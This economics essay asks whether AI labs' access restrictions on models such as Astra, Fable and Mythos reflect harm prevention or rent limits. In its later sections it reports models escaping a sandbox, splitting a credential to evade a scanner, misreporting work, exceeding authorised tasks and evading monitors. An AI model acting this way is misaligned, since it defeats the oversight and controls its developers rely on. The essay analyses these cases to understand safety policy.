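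Private information did matter, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI was trying to limit a rent. In the earlier example with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy system, the developer cut the trustworthy system's access mostly as a precaution against harm. It made the rest of the cut to reduce the rent, and only because the rent left it worse off in some way beyond the harm.

OpenAI's monitors look like a precaution too. They check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and they stop activity that appears to be unauthorised. OpenAI could switch them off if it knew that Astra was trustworthy, and would have more reason to keep them if it knew that Astra wasn't. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention any benefit that Astra would get from seeming more trustworthy than it is, apart from the chance to do damage.

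We also can't tell from Astra's better alignment scores whether the cyber limits were more a response to danger from the model or from its users. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about the model, better scores should have led to looser limits, but Astra's ability to do harm had grown at the same time. To separate the two dangers, we need a case where only the users change.

### One model, two levels of safeguards

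Anthropic provided such a case on the day OpenAI announced its findings about Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose extra safeguards block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations at launch.

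Anthropic's uncertainty about the model's abilities and aims is the same for both versions, so the difference in safeguards must be due mainly to who the users are. Vetted organisations may also be better at supervising a model that misbehaves, which could explain part of the difference. Anthropic says the extra safeguards target misuse by bad actors, such as people who want to build biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure.

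Here too, the developer had measured the capability. Anthropic judged that the model had the strongest overall cyber skills of any it had released. It also judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the restriction and said that its classifiers, programs that flag risky exchanges, would continue to block some harmless requests. They made fewer such mistakes than the classifiers of the previous version, Fable 5, did at launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that couldn't complete them.

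A developer could try to avoid these losses by having the model ask users what they intend, but attackers can falsely claim to be defenders. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Checks on users before they get access are harder to cheat.

OpenAI uses similar checks in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that many defenders had often been refused help because the companies feared helping hackers. Daybreak has two tiers. "Blue" removes the outer safeguards from a general model, and "Red" gives access to a model specially trained for security work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as requests for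 help bypassing a login.

| Model and type of access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The second row is low because the general model refuses most such requests even without the outer safeguards. Blue's benefit is in more routine defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, which this test doesn't measure.

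To get access, users must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work. Users with individual accounts must also use a hardware security key. These requirements partly verify users and partly screen them, because an attacker has more to fear from giving a real name than a defender does. Some honest users will also decide that the function isn't worth the trouble and stay with the restricted version.

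### Products made worse on purpose

Releasing a restricted version of a finished product is an old commercial practice. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) studies sellers that deliberately reduce the quality of some units so that they can sell those units for less without losing their best customers. In one example, IBM sold a cheaper version of a laser printer that was the same machine with added instructions to make it wait, which halved its printing speed. Such a seller may have to spend money to make the product worse, whereas Mussa and Rosen's monopolist saves money by making a basic version.

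This can be profitable. Suppose that half of a seller's customers are professionals who value the full product at 10 and a reduced version at 5, and the rest are casual users who value the two versions at 4 and 3. Copies cost nothing to make. If the seller offers only the full product, it charges 10, sells only to the professionals and earns an average of 5 per customer. If it also offers the reduced version for 3, it must lower the price of the full one to 8, since professionals would otherwise buy the reduced one. It then earns an average of 5.5 per customer, and would be willing to spend up to 1 to damage each reduced copy. Each professional pays 2 less, and the casual users now get a product.

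If the seller could tell professionals from casual users, it would give everyone the full product, charge professionals 10 and casual users 4, and earn 7 per customer on average. The damage is therefore a screening distortion, because the seller makes the product worth 1 less to each casual user in order to leave professionals a smaller rent.

Fable 5.1 is built like a product of this kind, since Anthropic adds safeguards to a model that could do more. But the safeguards seem to have a different purpose. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users are honest and value an advanced cyber function at 10 each. The other two are attackers who would each gain 50 from the function and do 1,000 of harm. Giving everyone access would create 980 of value for honest users and 2,000 of harm, so the developer withholds the function. If identity checks turn away 19 out of 20 attackers and no honest users, giving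 access to those who pass creates the same 980 of value for honest users and, on average, 100 of harm.

Any price above 10 would drive away the honest users but not the attackers, so a developer trying to prevent misuse has to check who its users are. A seller trying to raise revenue can instead let users sort themselves by what they pay.

The rent explanation fits this case well in one respect. The attacker gains 50 only because it can pass as an honest user, so the gain is by definition an information rent, and the developer restricts honest users to prevent it. But the rent goes to a user, not to the AI, and the developer objects to it only because of the harm. If attackers benefited from the function without damaging anything, the developer would have no reason to keep it from them. A seller, by contrast, loses money when a professional buys the cheap version, even if she does no harm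 with it.

The limited evidence on prices supports the misuse explanation. If legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is right, Anthropic charged the same for both versions of the previous model, $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). A seller of damaged goods would have charged more for the unrestricted version. OpenAI seems to use price to separate customers where misuse isn't the issue. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that subscribers paying $200 a month could use a very fast mode with OpenAI's lighter model, and those paying $500 could also use it with the strongest one. However, this price difference may partly reflect the cost of running the models.

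Commercial motives play some part in the safeguards. Axios reported that Fable 5 also passed some requests related to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, to the weaker model. Blocking distillation protects a company from cheap copies, but it also prevents people from making copies without safeguards. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a tool built on Mythos 5.1 that scans their code and suggests repairs. This gives paying customers some of the restricted model's skill, but only in a form that would be awkward for an attacker to use.

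### Two models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also restricted access when the problem was a model's behavior rather than its users' intentions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only OpenAI's staff used it, and OpenAI suspended their access after the model did things that the company's evaluations hadn't caught.

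In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the task's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results to the website. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

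OpenAI's ignorance of something important about its model doesn't mean the model had been hiding it. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. OpenAI's evaluations had missed such behaviour because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Part of the problem was that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which is a lack of ability rather than a secret preference. Because OpenAI hadn't foreseen the failures, the suspension couldn't have influenced what the model revealed beforehand.

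The difficulty was closer to hidden action. OpenAI's controls approved or blocked one step at a time, and a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The company therefore built a monitor that follows the whole series and can pause the work. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be minor. OpenAI gave staff limited access again because it had become better at seeing and stopping what the AI model did. Under Tian's model, we would expect a restriction due to hidden action to end this way.

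In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had just launched. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The new model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks. Mint adds that it was also less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one more likely to stay within its limits.

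OpenAI withheld this model from everyone outside the company because of faults it had already found, so it didn't need a hidden type to justify the decision. One of the faults did involve private information, since a model that misreports its work has information about what it did that the user lacks. But this information is about past actions, and OpenAI didn't withhold the model to stop another model from imitating it. Customers also lost less than the model's full value, because they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

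### Developments since October

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The new model was much better at cyber attacks. According to Infobae, it ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet the public version was less useful than its predecessor for permitted cyber work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it changed what the model refuses after finding that the model had become easier to trick. A larger number of honest users met refusals because the model could help attackers do more harm and was easier for them to misuse.

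GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment also became harder to judge. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, was better at evading monitors in some tests, and more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI said its behaviour was otherwise similar in most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That would be true if models behave better when they recognise a test, but the scores alone can't show whether they do. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating the omissions.

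OpenAI opened its security models to more defenders. On 5 November it announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that users faced more identity checks, and that the model would check in with OpenAI more often during risky work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. OpenAI learns nothing new about the model from knowing that a customer is NATO, so it would have had little reason to relax the limits for such customers if the model's hidden alignment had been the main reason for them. The extra check-ins suggest that OpenAI still worries about the model even when it trusts the user.

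According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. In the example with 98 honest users and two attackers, suppose each attacker could already do 600 of the 1,000 in harm with such a model. Opening the function to everyone would then add only 800 in harm, less than the 980 in value, so withholding it from everyone would no longer make sense. Checking users would still be better, because it would reduce the added harm to 40.

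### What a rent motive would look like

The clearest sign of a rent motive would be a developer withholding tools from a system it knew to be weak and harmless, only because a stronger or less trustworthy system could imitate it. The principal in the running example does the same when it limits the less capable agent to 4 units after learning its type.

An internal memo giving rent reduction as a reason would be good evidence of a rent motive. The reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic gave publicly in these four cases all concern what the restricted model, or somebody using it, might do. This is only weak evidence against a rent motive, since companies don't describe their decisions in the language of screening theory and may not publish all their reasons.

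Changes in the restrictions would be more informative. If developers are trying to limit rents, a reliable test for sandbagging should lead them to loosen the limits on systems it shows to be weak and leave the limits on the strongest unchanged. The principal in the running example does the same when a capable agent becomes less likely. If the restrictions are a precaution against harm, they should instead respond to developments such as repairs to vulnerable software or better ways to stop an attack.

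A developer that wanted to limit an AI's rent might also ration things that the AI valued but couldn't use to hurt anyone. Computing capacity in a sealed environment would be one example, if the AI wanted more of it and the developer had to pay for it.

If a user doing harmless defensive work had passed every check but kept getting refusals until she bought a more expensive plan, that would be strong evidence for the rent explanation.
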